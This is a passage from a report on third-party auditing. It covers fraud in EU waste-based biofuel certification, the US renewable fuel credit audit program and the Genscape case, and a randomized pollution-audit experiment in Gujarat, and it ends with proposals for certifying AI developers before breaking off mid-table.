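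Laboratory tests are little help in telling waste oil from fresh oil. The best-known test measures radiocarbon, which plants absorb from the air while they grow and which has long since decayed in crude oil. Neste (2026), a Finnish producer of renewable fuels, told EU regulators that the test reliably shows how much of a sample is biological but cannot distinguish fresh oil from waste oil. Both came from plants that were alive recently. Neste added that no well-established method yet exists for analysing what a feedstock consists of. Frying leaves chemical traces, but refining removes many of them, and a dishonest seller can blend in some real frying oil. Finding palm oil in a sample doesn't prove that the oil is fresh, since many Asian kitchens fry with palm oil.

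### How a false label passes the later checks

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a collector picks up 200 tonnes of used cooking oil a year from 400 restaurants. It also buys 800 tonnes of fresh palm oil through a sister company and records all 1,000 tonnes as used oil. A biodiesel plant makes 0.95 tonnes of fuel from each tonne of oil.

| Business | What its books show | What the auditor can confirm | Actual waste content |
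|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | 1,000 t of used oil bought and sold | Collection slips match sales | 200 t |
| Biodiesel plant | 1,000 t in, 950 t out | The yield is normal | 190 t |
| Trader | 950 t bought and sold | Purchases match sales | 190 t |
| Fuel supplier | 35,150 GJ, counted as 70,300 GJ | The proofs cover the volume | 7,030 GJ, which should count as 14,060 GJ |

Every account balances, and the plant's yield looks right because fresh palm oil turns into biodiesel at least as well as used oil does. Three of the four businesses may be honest, and their auditors may have done good work.

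Only the collector's records are false, and the evidence against them is spread across 400 restaurants. According to Neste, the current rules require an on-site audit of a place that generates waste only if it produces at least five tonnes a month. Each restaurant supplies half a tonne a year, and the collector claims two and a half, which is still far below the threshold. An auditor who samples by the square-root rule visits 20 restaurants and finds that all of them are real and sell their used oil. To catch the fraud, the auditor would have to ask each owner how much oil the kitchen uses, or find out about the sister company's purchases.

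### From the import surge to the German complaint

Imports of biodiesel from Asia rose sharply from 2022. Agence Europe's *EBB puts forward proposals to ensure that only sustainable biofuels contribute* reported that the European Biodiesel Board, which represents European producers, later pointed to this rise and to abnormal growth in the amount of waste feedstock on offer. The Board's members were losing business to the imports. China also has many restaurants and a large supply of genuine used oil, so the surge was only a reason to look more closely.

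In a notification to the Commission on 28 March 2023, the German environment ministry, supported by the Federal Office for Agriculture and Food (BLE), alleged that producers had made biodiesel from ineligible material and that certifiers had wrongly accepted it as fuel from listed wastes. All the fuel was certified under the voluntary scheme ISCC EU. Germany named four certification bodies as relevant to the case: China Quality Certification Centre, TÜV Nord, RINA Services and SCS Global Services. Being named was not a finding against any of them. In May the ministry sent the Commission details of further suspected cases.

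Because of the rule on mutual acceptance, Germany could only request an examination, which was due within six months.

ISCC meanwhile carried out integrity audits in China, some of them unannounced. In an integrity audit, the scheme sends its own assessor to a certified business to check whether the certification body did its job. ISCC withdrew the certificates of businesses where it found irregularities. It also gave the Commission copies of audit reports, including reports on the certification bodies' work in China.

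The Commission opened two trade investigations in the same year. One examined whether exporters were sending biodiesel through China and the United Kingdom to avoid EU duties on Indonesian fuel, and ended in May 2024 without new measures. The other examined whether Chinese producers were selling below a fair price, and led to a permanent duty under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/261* (2025). Because a dumping case depends on prices and costs, the Commission could impose the duty without establishing what the fuel was made from.

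### What the Commission decided

A committee of member-state representatives approved the draft decision on 3 June 2025, and the Commission announced the outcome on 18 July. The Norwegian legal information service Europalov reproduces the Commission's reasoning in *Fornybardirektivet 2018 om økt bruk av fornybar energi (RED II)* (2025). The examination covered fuel imported between April 2022, when the Commission's current recognition of ISCC took effect, and the end of 2024.

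The Commission could not conclude with certainty that anyone had broken the sustainability rules or committed fraud, nor could it conclude that the fuel had met the rules. But it found "serious irregularities" in how ISCC and the certification bodies had done their work.

OFI Magazine's *EC finds no evidence of fraud involving biodiesel imports from China* presented the outcome of the Commission's examination as close to an acquittal, although it also mentioned systemic weaknesses in the audits. EU Chemicals Platform's *Commission concludes examination of potential Chinese biofuel imports fraud* (2025) reported more accurately that the Commission had not confirmed fraud and had left German authorities free to investigate further. If an auditor fails to check a collector properly, the audit cannot establish whether the collector was honest. The irregularities were therefore a reason to distrust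 the certificates, but they did not show that the fuel was fake.

ISCC had withdrawn certificates, but no one had declared the proofs of sustainability for the related batches invalid. Withdrawing a certificate only stops the business from issuing new proofs. If a plant ships 5,000 tonnes a month from January and loses its certificate at the end of October, the 50,000 tonnes it has already shipped keep their proofs. Suppliers in Europe can still count that fuel toward renewable fuel targets, and can count it twice if it is labelled as waste-based.

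The Commission let Germany ask suppliers for further evidence about the fuel if Germany considered that useful. The certificates concerned were to remain valid until Germany decided otherwise. When the Commission offered this remedy, almost 28 months had passed since the notification. The Commission acknowledged that suppliers had probably already sold or accounted for the fuel, so nobody could verify it any longer.

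Laboratory tests can show little about the origin of vegetable oil, so even a sealed sample from every ship might not have settled the question. Investigators would have needed bank records, transport documents and interviews with restaurant owners in China, preferably within weeks of delivery. A private scheme cannot compel anyone to hand over records or give interviews, and the Commission relied largely on what ISCC and other interested parties sent it.

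### ISCC's defence

ISCC could point out that it had sent assessors, withdrawn certificates and given the Commission the reports on which the criticism was based. The examination had not shown that any batch was fraudulent. In July 2025, according to EU Reporter, the Commission considered the existing rules adequate for many cases if people applied them properly.

Industry participants told the price-reporting agency Argus that officials were considering a two-and-a-half-year pause in the obligation to accept ISCC EU certificates for waste-based fuels. This was the harshest measure under discussion, and it would have applied only to ISCC. During the pause, governments could have decided for themselves whether to accept the certificates. ISCC replied that such a step had no legal basis. There is no mention of a pause in the reasoning behind the 2025 decision.

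Another practical objection to the pause was that audit firms often work for several schemes, so a Chinese plant could have moved to one of ISCC's competitors and been visited by the same auditor. But the threat of a pause would have given ISCC a strong reason to supervise its certification bodies more closely. ISCC's defence is also weaker on supervision than on fraud. A scheme exists to make sure that its auditors' work is reliable, and the Commission could not rely on it here.

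### Counting the waste instead of the paperwork

An outsider can sometimes test a waste claim without seeing an audit report, by comparing the amount sellers claim with the amount that could exist. Oil from palm mill waste water is the clearest example. Mills make roughly 80 million tonnes of palm oil a year. If each tonne leaves three tonnes of waste water, and a mill can skim off oil equal to 0.5% of that water, the world's mills could supply about 1.2 million tonnes a year.

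The environmental group T&E calculated in a more careful 2025 estimate that the world could produce just over 1 million tonnes. It also estimated that the EU and the United Kingdom alone had used nearly 2 million tonnes of fuel from this source in 2023.

T&E campaigns against palm fuel, and the result of the comparison depends on how much oil mills leave in their wastewater. If the recoverable share were 1% instead of 0.5%, the rough estimate of world supply would double and the gap would close, but only if every mill collected all of this oil and sent it to Europe, which is hard to believe. The comparison is good evidence that sellers mislabelled some of the fuel. It doesn't show which cargoes are genuine, and a regulator needs to know that to refuse a particular batch.

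Industry groups in Germany have made broader accusations. BDBe (2026), the German bioethanol association, said together with other bioenergy groups that a large part of the fuel sold as "advanced", meaning made from certain listed wastes and residues, was presumably not made from them. The oilseed growers' association UFOP mentions another suspected case, involving mislabelled palm waste oil from Malaysia, in *Amendment to GHG Quota Act sets precedent for fraud prevention* (2026). Both associations represent producers who would sell more if imports fell, and neither statement includes an estimate of the scale of the fraud.

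Even so, the amounts at stake are large. UFOP, citing the BLE, reports that Germany counted about 2.1 million tonnes of biodiesel and similar diesel substitutes towards its climate quota in 2024, and that waste oils and fats accounted for 82% of that total.

Schemes and regulators can apply the same arithmetic in individual audits by setting a yield cap, which limits how much waste a business may declare for its size. For example, a palm oil mill might produce 100,000 tonnes of oil a year and recover another 900 tonnes from its waste water. If the cap were 1.5% of output, an auditor would reject a claim of 5,000 tonnes, but the mill could still declare 1,500 tonnes and pass off 600 tonnes of ordinary palm oil as waste. A tighter cap would reduce this fraud but would penalise an old mill that really does lose more oil into its waste water. Caps therefore work best against large frauds, because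 a careful cheat will stay just below them.

### Germany's new law

Germany has gone further than the EU. Its *Zweites Gesetz zur Weiterentwicklung der Treibhausgasminderungs-Quote* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), in force since 7 June 2026, changes what fuel suppliers may count towards the national quota. The quota requires them to cut the emissions of the fuel they sell by a rising percentage.

Germany had allowed double counting for advanced fuels beyond a minimum share. The law ended this retroactively from 1 January 2026, and UFOP welcomed the change, saying it removed a central incentive for fraud. From 2027 the law also excludes fuel made from palm oil residues, including mill waste water. UFOP had supported the exclusion, arguing that the temptation to cheat is great and on-site checks are difficult. This is a serious loss for an honest mill, which can no longer sell a real waste product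 to the German biofuel market, but German officials no longer have to tell its oil from the counterfeit. A seller could still relabel the oil as some other waste.

The reward for a false label has shrunk but not disappeared. Germany's quota rewards emissions savings, and biodiesel from used cooking oil has a default saving of 84%. A tonne of it saves about 2.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide on paper, compared with 2.1 tonnes for rapeseed biodiesel with a 60% saving. Palm biodiesel normally earns nothing under the quota. A supplier that misses the quota pays €600 per tonne of carbon dioxide, so in a very tight market, a tonne of falsely labelled palm biodiesel could save the supplier up to about €1,750 in penalties. Demand will also grow because the quota rises from 12% in 2026 to 17.5% in 2027 and 65% in 2040.

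Under the law, biofuel will not count from 2027 if the plant that made it refuses to let an authority from an EU member state carry out an on-site check during business hours. These checks are meant to supervise the certification bodies. UFOP attributes the rule partly to Chinese producers' refusal to have suspected fraud investigated. Germany has no authority to send inspectors into a Chinese factory, but it can decide what its own suppliers may count, so a plant that wants German customers now has a reason to admit inspectors.

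In *Die Fortschreibung der Treibhausgasminderungs-Quote als Starthilfe für den Wasserstoffmarkthochlauf*, Kisker and Hoffmann (2026) consider the similar condition for hydrogen-based fuels and think that better fraud prevention could help stabilise prices in the quota market. For waste oil, however, the requirement covers the plants that make the fuel. In the example of the 400 restaurants, a German inspector at the biodiesel plant would find a normal yield and genuine invoices from the collector. The visit would catch a plant that exists only on paper, or one that buys palm oil itself. To catch the collector, the inspector would have to trace the oil back from the plant's records, and the law gives no comparable leverage beyond the plant.

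### Who loses when a proof is false

German law has also protected buyers who acted in good faith. If investigators discovered a fraud after the proof had been issued, the supplier could keep counting the fuel. VDB, the German biofuel producers' association, notes that other member states have no such exception and considers it essential to remove Germany's.

In August 2026 the German government sent the Commission a draft that would end the protection and create a legal basis for revoking proofs retroactively, according to Argus' *Germany sends biofuel certificate change proposal to EU* (2026). The draft had been known in much the same form for a year. For hydrogen-based fuels, the law of June 2026 already treats a proof as void if it is forged or contains a false statement.

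The change would move the loss from the public to the fuel supplier. A supplier that had counted 1,000 tonnes of fuel falsely certified as made from waste would have to buy replacements or pay the penalty. FuelsEurope (2026), which represents European fuel suppliers, objects that companies at the end of the chain can see little of what happens upstream and bought the fuel with valid certificates. Suppliers can indeed see little of what happens at the restaurants, but a large supplier can choose whom it buys from, insist on visiting the collectors and write a refund clause into its contracts. As long as the law protects suppliers that buy in good faith, it has little reason to do so, and may even be better off not knowing whether the fuel is genuine.

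The German cabinet had approved amendments to the sustainability rules by early November (Biofuels International, *UFOP welcomes Cabinet’s move to strengthen biofuel fraud prevention*, 2026). Under the amendments, inspections will become more frequent, and an auditor who sees signs of a breach during a visit will have to take samples and send them to an accredited laboratory. Testing samples can expose fossil diesel sold as biodiesel, but it is much less useful for detecting fresh palm oil sold as used oil, for the reasons Neste gives.

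Certification bodies will also need accreditation from the German accreditation body, but only from 2028. The campaign group Klimabetrug Stoppen had already criticised the August draft for delaying stricter requirements for these firms until 2027. The government wanted to avoid a shortage of accredited auditors.

### The Union database

The EU's main technical remedy is the Union database, the tracing system the Commission was still setting up in 2023. In July 2025 it was working but not yet mandatory, according to EU Reporter. In August 2026 Eurogas was still complaining of delays in bringing it into operation. Germany's new law requires suppliers to enter their data once the environment ministry announces that the database is running.

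A shared database can stop a trader from selling the same proof to two customers, because the first sale removes it from the trader's account. It can also show where a suspect batch went, so after a finding like the one in China, an official could trace the affected proofs in an afternoon instead of writing to every trader in the chain. If the database covers all collectors, someone can add up how much used oil they claim to have collected in one city and compare the total with the city's population.

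However, the collector in the earlier example would enter 1,000 tonnes of used cooking oil, and the database would trace that false entry to the pump. Detecting such entries therefore depends largely on who may compare the accounts of different businesses. Neste supports access for customs officers and fraud investigators but wants auditors to see only the data strictly necessary for a particular audit. Its concern about trade secrets is fair, since a full transaction history reveals a company's customers and volumes. But an auditor with such limited access could miss that two collectors both claim the whole output of the same restaurant. The database could flag such overlaps without showing the auditor a competitor's accounts.

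The Commission's draft audit rules would also require customs documents for imports. Neste argues that these documents add nothing to traceability and could delay the database further. FuelsEurope would prefer that customs officers and certification authorities exchange information and each stay within their own expertise.

### The revision of the EU audit rules

The European Commission responded to the Chinese case by promising to revise Implementing Regulation 2022/996. It first planned to do so in early 2026, but in April it expected to complete its review by the end of the year. In August industry groups were still commenting on a leaked draft.

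The draft would require more frequent audits and the rotation of certification bodies. It would also lower the threshold for a mandatory visit to a source of waste from five tonnes a month to one, and some sources could no longer be audited as a group. At present, a collector can hide 800 tonnes of palm oil a year by attributing it to 14 invented restaurants, each supplying just under five tonnes a month. With a threshold of one tonne, the collector would need 67, which would take more forged paperwork and give an auditor more chances to notice a restaurant that doesn't exist.

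For high-risk feedstocks that remain eligible for group audits, auditors would have to visit at least the square root of the number of members, and those visited would have to account for at least a quarter of the group's volume. If the 400 restaurants were such a group and claimed equal amounts, the auditor would visit 100 of them instead of 20. Neste proposes 15%, which would mean 60. Eurogas considers individual visits to small sources unworkable and would let restaurants declare their own oil, with plausibility checks and visits to a sample. The companies are right that the visits cost money and that auditors are scarce, but a dishonest collector would forge exactly this kind of declaration. If visits have to be rationed, it makes sense to concentrate them on collectors who claim unusually large amounts per restaurant.

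The draft would also tighten mass balance by requiring materials that share an account to have identical physical and chemical characteristics, where similar ones are enough at present. FuelsEurope fears that this would push the industry towards separate tanks and supply chains at great expense, without improving verification. Its argument is the stronger one in the Chinese case, because keeping palm oil in a separate tank would not reveal that its label was false.

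The hardest dispute is over the proofs that stayed valid in 2025. Under the draft Neste saw in May, an auditor who found a critical breach would have to identify and annul all the proofs "potentially" affected since the previous audit, along the whole chain. Neste finds the word "potentially" dangerously vague. It also fears that auditors would hesitate to report breaches if companies could sue them, and wants national authorities to decide instead. FuelsEurope wants annulment limited to volumes that an authority has confirmed as fraudulent, within the same compliance year, and a grace period for suppliers to buy replacements. Eurogas also wants clear triggers for annulment, such as proven fraud.

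The industry's standard would have left every proof valid in the case that prompted the reform, because the Commission examined the Chinese fuel for more than two years and confirmed no fraud. The draft goes too far in the other direction if it lets one auditor's suspicion void a year of deliveries, including the 200 tonnes that really came from restaurants. A national authority could instead suspend the doubtful proofs quickly and give the supplier a fixed period to show where the oil came from. If the supplier could not show a credible origin, the fuel would stop counting, even if nobody could prove who had lied.

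## Making auditors answerable in US fuel credits and in Gujarat

After the doubts about Chinese biodiesel, ISCC withdrew certificates from the businesses it distrusted, but no EU rule required their auditors to compensate for fuel they had wrongly approved. The United States briefly had such a rule for biofuel. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers went further and changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories. Their experiment tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on their clients, though it did not involve biofuel.

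### Tradable credits for American biofuel

Under the Renewable Fuel Standard, which Congress created in 2005, refiners and importers of petrol and diesel must use credits, formally called Renewable Identification Numbers (RINs), to account for a set volume of renewable fuel each year. A producer generates between 1 and 1.7 credits per gallon, depending on the fuel, and enters them in a database run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Once a blender mixes the biofuel into ordinary fuel, the credits can be sold separately from the fuel, so a refinery that does no blending can comply by buying credits. Companies traded about 25 billion credits in 2022, worth some $38 billion.

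The buyer of a separated credit receives no fuel, which makes it easy to sell credits for nonexistent fuel. Some fraudsters set up sham production plants. Others sent finished fuel back through a plant as raw material and claimed new credits for it. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Must Improve Controls and Integrate Its Information System* (2023), 13 companies traded nearly 339 million invalid credits and collected about $87 million.

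At first, buyers bore the whole risk. A refiner that had used a false credit had to buy a valid replacement and could be fined, even if the seller had deceived it. The Inspector General counted 68 companies that had bought 164 million of the fraudulent credits and paid $8.1 million in penalties, or about five cents a credit.

This liability made refiners more careful. They began inspecting producers themselves, but inspections were expensive, so they bought mainly from large, well-known companies. Small producers with good fuel struggled to sell their credits. Germany may see the same effect if it stops protecting suppliers who bought false proofs in good faith.

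### Who had to replace a false credit

The EPA responded with a voluntary audit program, which it finalised in *RFS Renewable Identification Number (RIN) Quality Assurance Program* (EPA, 2014) after a trial period that began in February 2013. An auditor registers with the EPA and submits a plan for approval, then visits the plant, reviews its documents and keeps monitoring it. The auditor must check, among other things, that the feedstock qualifies and that nobody has already claimed credits for the same fuel.

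During the trial period there were two versions, A and B. They differed mainly in how strict the audit was and in who paid if a credit turned out to be false:

| Type of credit | Who replaces it if the producer fails to | Can the buyer be fined? |
|---|---|---|
| Not audited under the program | The buyer | Yes |
| Option A, 2013–2014 | The auditor | Not if it meets certain conditions |
| Option B, 2013–2014 | The buyer, with a small exemption | Not if it meets certain conditions |
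| Single version since 2015 | The buyer | Not if it meets certain conditions |

Option A gave auditors a strong reason to be careful. Suppose an auditor earns one cent for each credit it approves and must pay 60 cents to replace each false one. One false credit then wipes out the income from 60 good ones, and a single fraudulent plant could bankrupt a small audit firm. The guarantee to replace false credits is worth little unless the auditor can pay. One applicant, Genscape, assured the EPA that its parent company, the Daily Mail and General Trust, had annual revenue of $2.5 billion.

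The EPA phased out option A in the final rule. Kotrba (2014), in *EPA issues final QAP rule, phases out more costly QAP-A option*, describes it as much more stringent and therefore more expensive. The requirement that auditors guarantee credits thus lasted only about two years. Most producers go without an audit. According to the EPA, auditors check only about 8% of all credits under the program.

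### What Genscape found and what it approved

Genscape, a Kentucky company, presented itself as a leading expert in monitoring renewable fuel plants. In 2013 Gen-X Energy Group hired it to audit a plant in Washington State and another in Georgia, which belonged to a Gen-X subsidiary. Both had registered to make renewable diesel from food waste. The EPA later described what happened in a decision included in the court file for *Genscape, Inc. v. EPA* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, 2019).

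In November 2013 Genscape noticed strange truck movements at the Georgia plant and suspected that finished fuel was leaving and coming back as feedstock, earning new credits each time. Its staff watched delivery trucks drive to a nearby pawn shop and return without delivering anything. They visited two addresses given for one feedstock supplier and found no sign of a working business at either. A vehicle "aggressively followed" one of the auditors.

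A formal investigation in early 2014 raised further doubts. Another supplier refused to cooperate, and Genscape could not trace any supplier's material back to food waste. According to the plant's records, trucks loaded and unloaded faster than was physically possible. One of the plant's customers and one of its suppliers shared a registered agent, a disbarred lawyer who had spent 78 months in prison for financial fraud.

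In April 2014 Genscape told Gen-X that the credits from November and December 2013 might be invalid. It also told the Georgia plant to dye its finished fuel red, so that anyone could recognise the fuel if it came back as feedstock. This was a cheap and sensible test, but the EPA found that Genscape had not enforced the dyeing procedure or made sure the plant installed the cameras Genscape had asked for.

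In September 2014 Genscape approved the credits anyway, although it did not have to formally approve credits from the trial period. It had verified 71,394,322 fraudulent credits under option A. Just over a year later the president of Gen-X pleaded guilty to generating at least 72 million fraudulent credits, and was sentenced to eight years in prison.

### Genscape's defence and the settlement

In January 2017 the EPA announced that it intended to bar Genscape from the program and make it replace the credits. DTN's *RIN Auditor Hit* (2017) put the cost at about $68 million, with credits then trading near $1 each. In its final decision in May 2019, the EPA revoked Genscape's registration and ordered the company to replace 69,168,201 credits within 60 days.

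Genscape argued that approving the credits had been reasonable, that it was itself a victim of the fraud and that the EPA had not given it a fair process. In 2017 it had also said that its audit plan caught invalid credits that would otherwise have gone undetected, according to Advanced Biofuels USA's *EPA Seeks to Ban Genscape from Verifying Renewable Fuel Credits*. Nobody at Genscape was charged with a crime.

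The fraud at Gen-X is proven, and there is no evidence that Genscape took part. But Genscape's claim to have been deceived is weak, because its own staff had collected most of the evidence. Unlike the auditors in the Chinese case, they followed the trucks and visited the suppliers, and the audit failed only when someone had to act on what they found.

Genscape challenged the order in court. The court suspended it, and the two sides settled in 2022. Genscape, which had by then left the fuel auditing business, agreed to buy and retire 24 million credits, about a third of the original demand, over four years. Gen-X never replaced any credits, and buyers who met the program's conditions did not have to, so the remaining 45 million presumably still count as renewable fuel that somebody used.

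The threat of such a large bill may have failed because Genscape would have to pay only if someone else exposed the fraud. Rejecting the credits would have hurt Genscape immediately, because it had already approved them informally and Gen-X was a paying client. This is a guess at its motives, but the EPA Office of Inspector General also saw the case as a sign that Genscape had not acted independently of the producer.

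The Inspector General found that the program still had this weakness in 2023. Producers paid their auditors and had to approve them before an audit could begin. Auditors could also sell a producer other services, such as the engineering review it needed to register, and then check their own work. A lawyer in the EPA's enforcement office called the program ineffective for this reason. The EPA replied that it had recently tightened its rules on auditor independence and would review auditors' other services every year.

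The EPA also neglected some simple checks of its own. In a test version of the database, the Inspector General's staff registered a fictitious company with no production capacity and generated 1,000 credits. The EPA agreed to start looking for producers that claim more credits than their plants could earn. This check would catch a sham plant that overstates its output, but not one that recirculates the same fuel to claim credits twice while staying within its stated capacity.

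### Pollution audits that nobody believed

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat, one of India's most industrial states, sued the state government over factory waste in an irrigation canal, and the High Court ordered yearly audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visits each factory three times a year, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution control board. Until the reform, the factory chose the auditor and negotiated the fee.

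The court had tried to prevent conflicts of interest. Auditors needed a new licence every two years and could lose it for a false report. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, a limit similar to the rotation the European Commission is now considering for biofuel. Even so, regulators, auditors and factory owners all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. A factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, well below the cost of taking the measurements.

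Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the pollution board. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants, and assigned 233 at random to new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
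- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. Factories under the old rules paid 24,000 rupees on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

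To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted each re-checked reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the normal spread of readings for that pollutant. If an auditor reported 140 units of dust, the re-check found 240 and the spread was 100, the dust score would be −1. The researchers then averaged the scores across pollutants.

### More honest reports and less pollution

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The table's first two rows cover dust from boiler chimneys, and the last covers all the pollutants measured.

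| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| All readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the dust limit, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Most of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported a suspicious number of readings just under the limit.

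Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they were assigned to a factory than when the factory hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories under the old rules also account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings,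 the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

Few factories moved from breaking the limits to meeting them. The heaviest polluters made nearly all the cuts, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. When the pollution board's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases. When they found pollution less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%. More accurate audits would probably have changed little if the board had not been willing to use them.

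Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that auditors and re-checkers might start to collude if it ran longer.

### Which of the four changes did the work?

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the new rules contributed, because every factory in the treatment group was subject to all of them at once. Testing each part separately would have required many more factories. But the data contain some clues.

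The best evidence is for the accuracy bonus. When it began in the second year, auditors working under the new rules reported pollution levels 0.26 standard deviations higher than before, with no similar jump under the old rules. But auditors had already begun reporting more honestly in the first year, so the bonus cannot explain the whole effect. Since the bonus was introduced at all the factories at the same time, something else that happened then could also have contributed to the jump.

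The evidence that the re-checks mattered is weaker. Auditors who had recently been re-checked at a factory under the old rules became more accurate at other such factories, presumably because they realised they could be re-checked again. Higher pay alone probably did little, because audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra income yet kept misreporting for the factories that hired them.

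Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors are re-checked but factories still choose them, lenient auditors will win more business. If auditors are assigned at random but the fee does not cover the cost of measuring, they will invent the readings. If the fee is generous but there are no re-checks, auditors can keep the extra money without doing more work, or take a bribe as well.

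This also helps explain why option A failed in the United States. Genscape stood to lose a great deal if it approved false credits, but the producer chose and paid it, and nobody routinely repeated its checks. Gujarat's auditors risked far less money per mistake, but there was a one-in-five chance that someone would re-check a reading within weeks.

### What Gujarat kept

The pollution board approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the High Court's consent, and introduced them across the state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the factory nor an official can pick one. The factory again pays its auditor, according to J-PAL, but the fee is fixed. Having the factory pay may matter less than it seems, because a factory that can't choose its auditor or bargain over the fee has little besides a bribe to offer in return for a good report.

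The re-checks, which would help catch such bribes, were still missing in 2019. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that officials were reviewing audit reports in the office instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. Its publisher, 3ie, which funds and promotes studies of development programs, suggests that they may have lacked money or staff, or that auditors may have resisted. The statewide system may therefore not achieve the 80% reduction in false reports, because it left out the re-checks and the bonus that depends on them, two of the four parts that produced that reduction.

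The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the same reform but did not adopt it. They had no system of third-party auditors to build on, and their factories continued to certify their own compliance. India has since moved towards a national system. Its Environment Audit Rules, in force since August 2025, set the first formal criteria for certifying private environmental auditors, according to Enviliance's *India Publishes Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to Certify Third-Party Auditors*. The rules also provide for assigning auditors at random, but Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* regards the auditors' capacity and independence as open questions.

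### Where there are few auditors or nothing to re-measure

Gujarat had about 40 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. It also had engineering colleges that could re-check the audits and never competed with the firms for clients. If an industry has only five competent audit firms, the regulator can still assign them at random, but it will hesitate to ban one that does poor work, because a fifth of the audits would go undone. It may also find that the only people qualified to re-check the audits are the firms' competitors or former colleagues.

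Random assignment is also wasteful when an auditor needs months to understand a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. They add that audit firms have more reason to protect their reputations when there are few of them, although the record of American credit rating agencies and corporate auditors suggests that reputation is not enough.

The re-checks worked because pollution can be measured twice. The colleges tested the same chimney or drain for the same substances with the same equipment, usually while the factory was still running in much the same way. Readings vary from day to day, but these differences tend to cancel out over many visits, so an auditor whose readings were always too low stood out.

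A second team could re-check some of biofuel auditors' work in this way, by looking at the same satellite images or visiting some of the restaurants that an auditor claims to have visited. But it would have to visit soon after the auditor, as the Chinese case showed. ISCC's integrity audits also re-check auditors' work, though ISCC depends on fees from the businesses it certifies.

It is much harder to re-check a judgement, such as whether a trader's procedures are adequate or an AI developer's safety tests are thorough enough. A second auditor can give a different opinion, but no measurement can show which of them is right. If auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with each other, they would learn to give the conventional answer.

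Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which the regulator secretly changes something and pays the auditor based on whether they report it. For instance, a regulator could plant a forged collection slip in an oil collector's files. This would test the auditor without anyone knowing whether the rest of the files are genuine. But the regulator would probably need the collector's help to plant the slip, and a collector who wants to keep a friendly auditor could warn them.

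## What researchers have proposed for AI from other certified industries

Several groups of researchers have looked for ways to check AI developers in older industries, including sustainable farming, aviation and corporate accounting. Under most of their proposals, auditors would examine a developer's tests, records and procedures, which are largely inputs to safety. Only one proposal makes its higher certificates depend on measured real-world effects.

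### Who makes a developer comply?

Matus and Veale (2021), in *Certification Systems for Machine Learning*, argue that the most prominent efforts to certify AI were wrongly based on networking standards. Those efforts centred on standards bodies such as ISO and the IEEE, an engineers' association. Companies follow the Wi-Fi standard without being forced to, because laptops that don't meet it can't get online. Developers have no such incentive to follow a standard for collecting training data, because their models work just as well if they ignore it and customers can't see the difference.

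Matus and Veale find a closer match in sustainability certification. Both fields deal with credence qualities, such as how a developer collected its data or how much carbon it emitted while training a model. In both, many firms along a supply chain share the work but benefit unevenly. They therefore use research on sustainability schemes to draw lessons for designing AI certification.

If these researchers are right, an auditor has to examine more than the finished model, because it doesn't show how a contractor's staff labelled the data. Someone also has to create the pressure to comply that would arise by itself in a network. EU quotas create this pressure for biofuel.

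Biofuel certification and technical standards overlap, since biofuel auditors in the EU will need accreditation under an ISO standard. Large customers can also pressure companies to adopt a standard. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, give the example of SOC 2, a voluntary auditing standard for how companies protect customer data. It spread without a law because corporate buyers began to demand it from their suppliers. But those buyers were protecting their own data, and an AI developer's customers have less reason to demand a certificate that mainly protects other people.

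Sustainability schemes may be the better model, but they may still disappoint, since palm oil certification saved only a small area of forest. The comparison also leaves open whether to check inputs or outcomes. Of the two qualities mentioned above, data collection is an input and carbon emissions are an outcome, but a developer would probably calculate its emissions from an input, the electricity on its bills, as a biodiesel plant does from its gas bill.

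### What biofuels suggest about cost and competence

Faveri and Auld wrote their comparison for a workshop on a Canadian bill, then before parliament, that would have let an official order audits of AI systems. They examined EU biofuels, EU data protection, Canadian food safety and Canadian data privacy, and asked the same four questions about each. The table shows their answers for biofuels beside evidence missing from that case.

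| Question | Faveri and Auld on biofuels | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do audits cost small firms too much? | Group audits and cautious default values reduce the burden, though land and carbon checks can cover a group only if its farms are similar | Auditors who visit only a sample can miss false claims by the rest |
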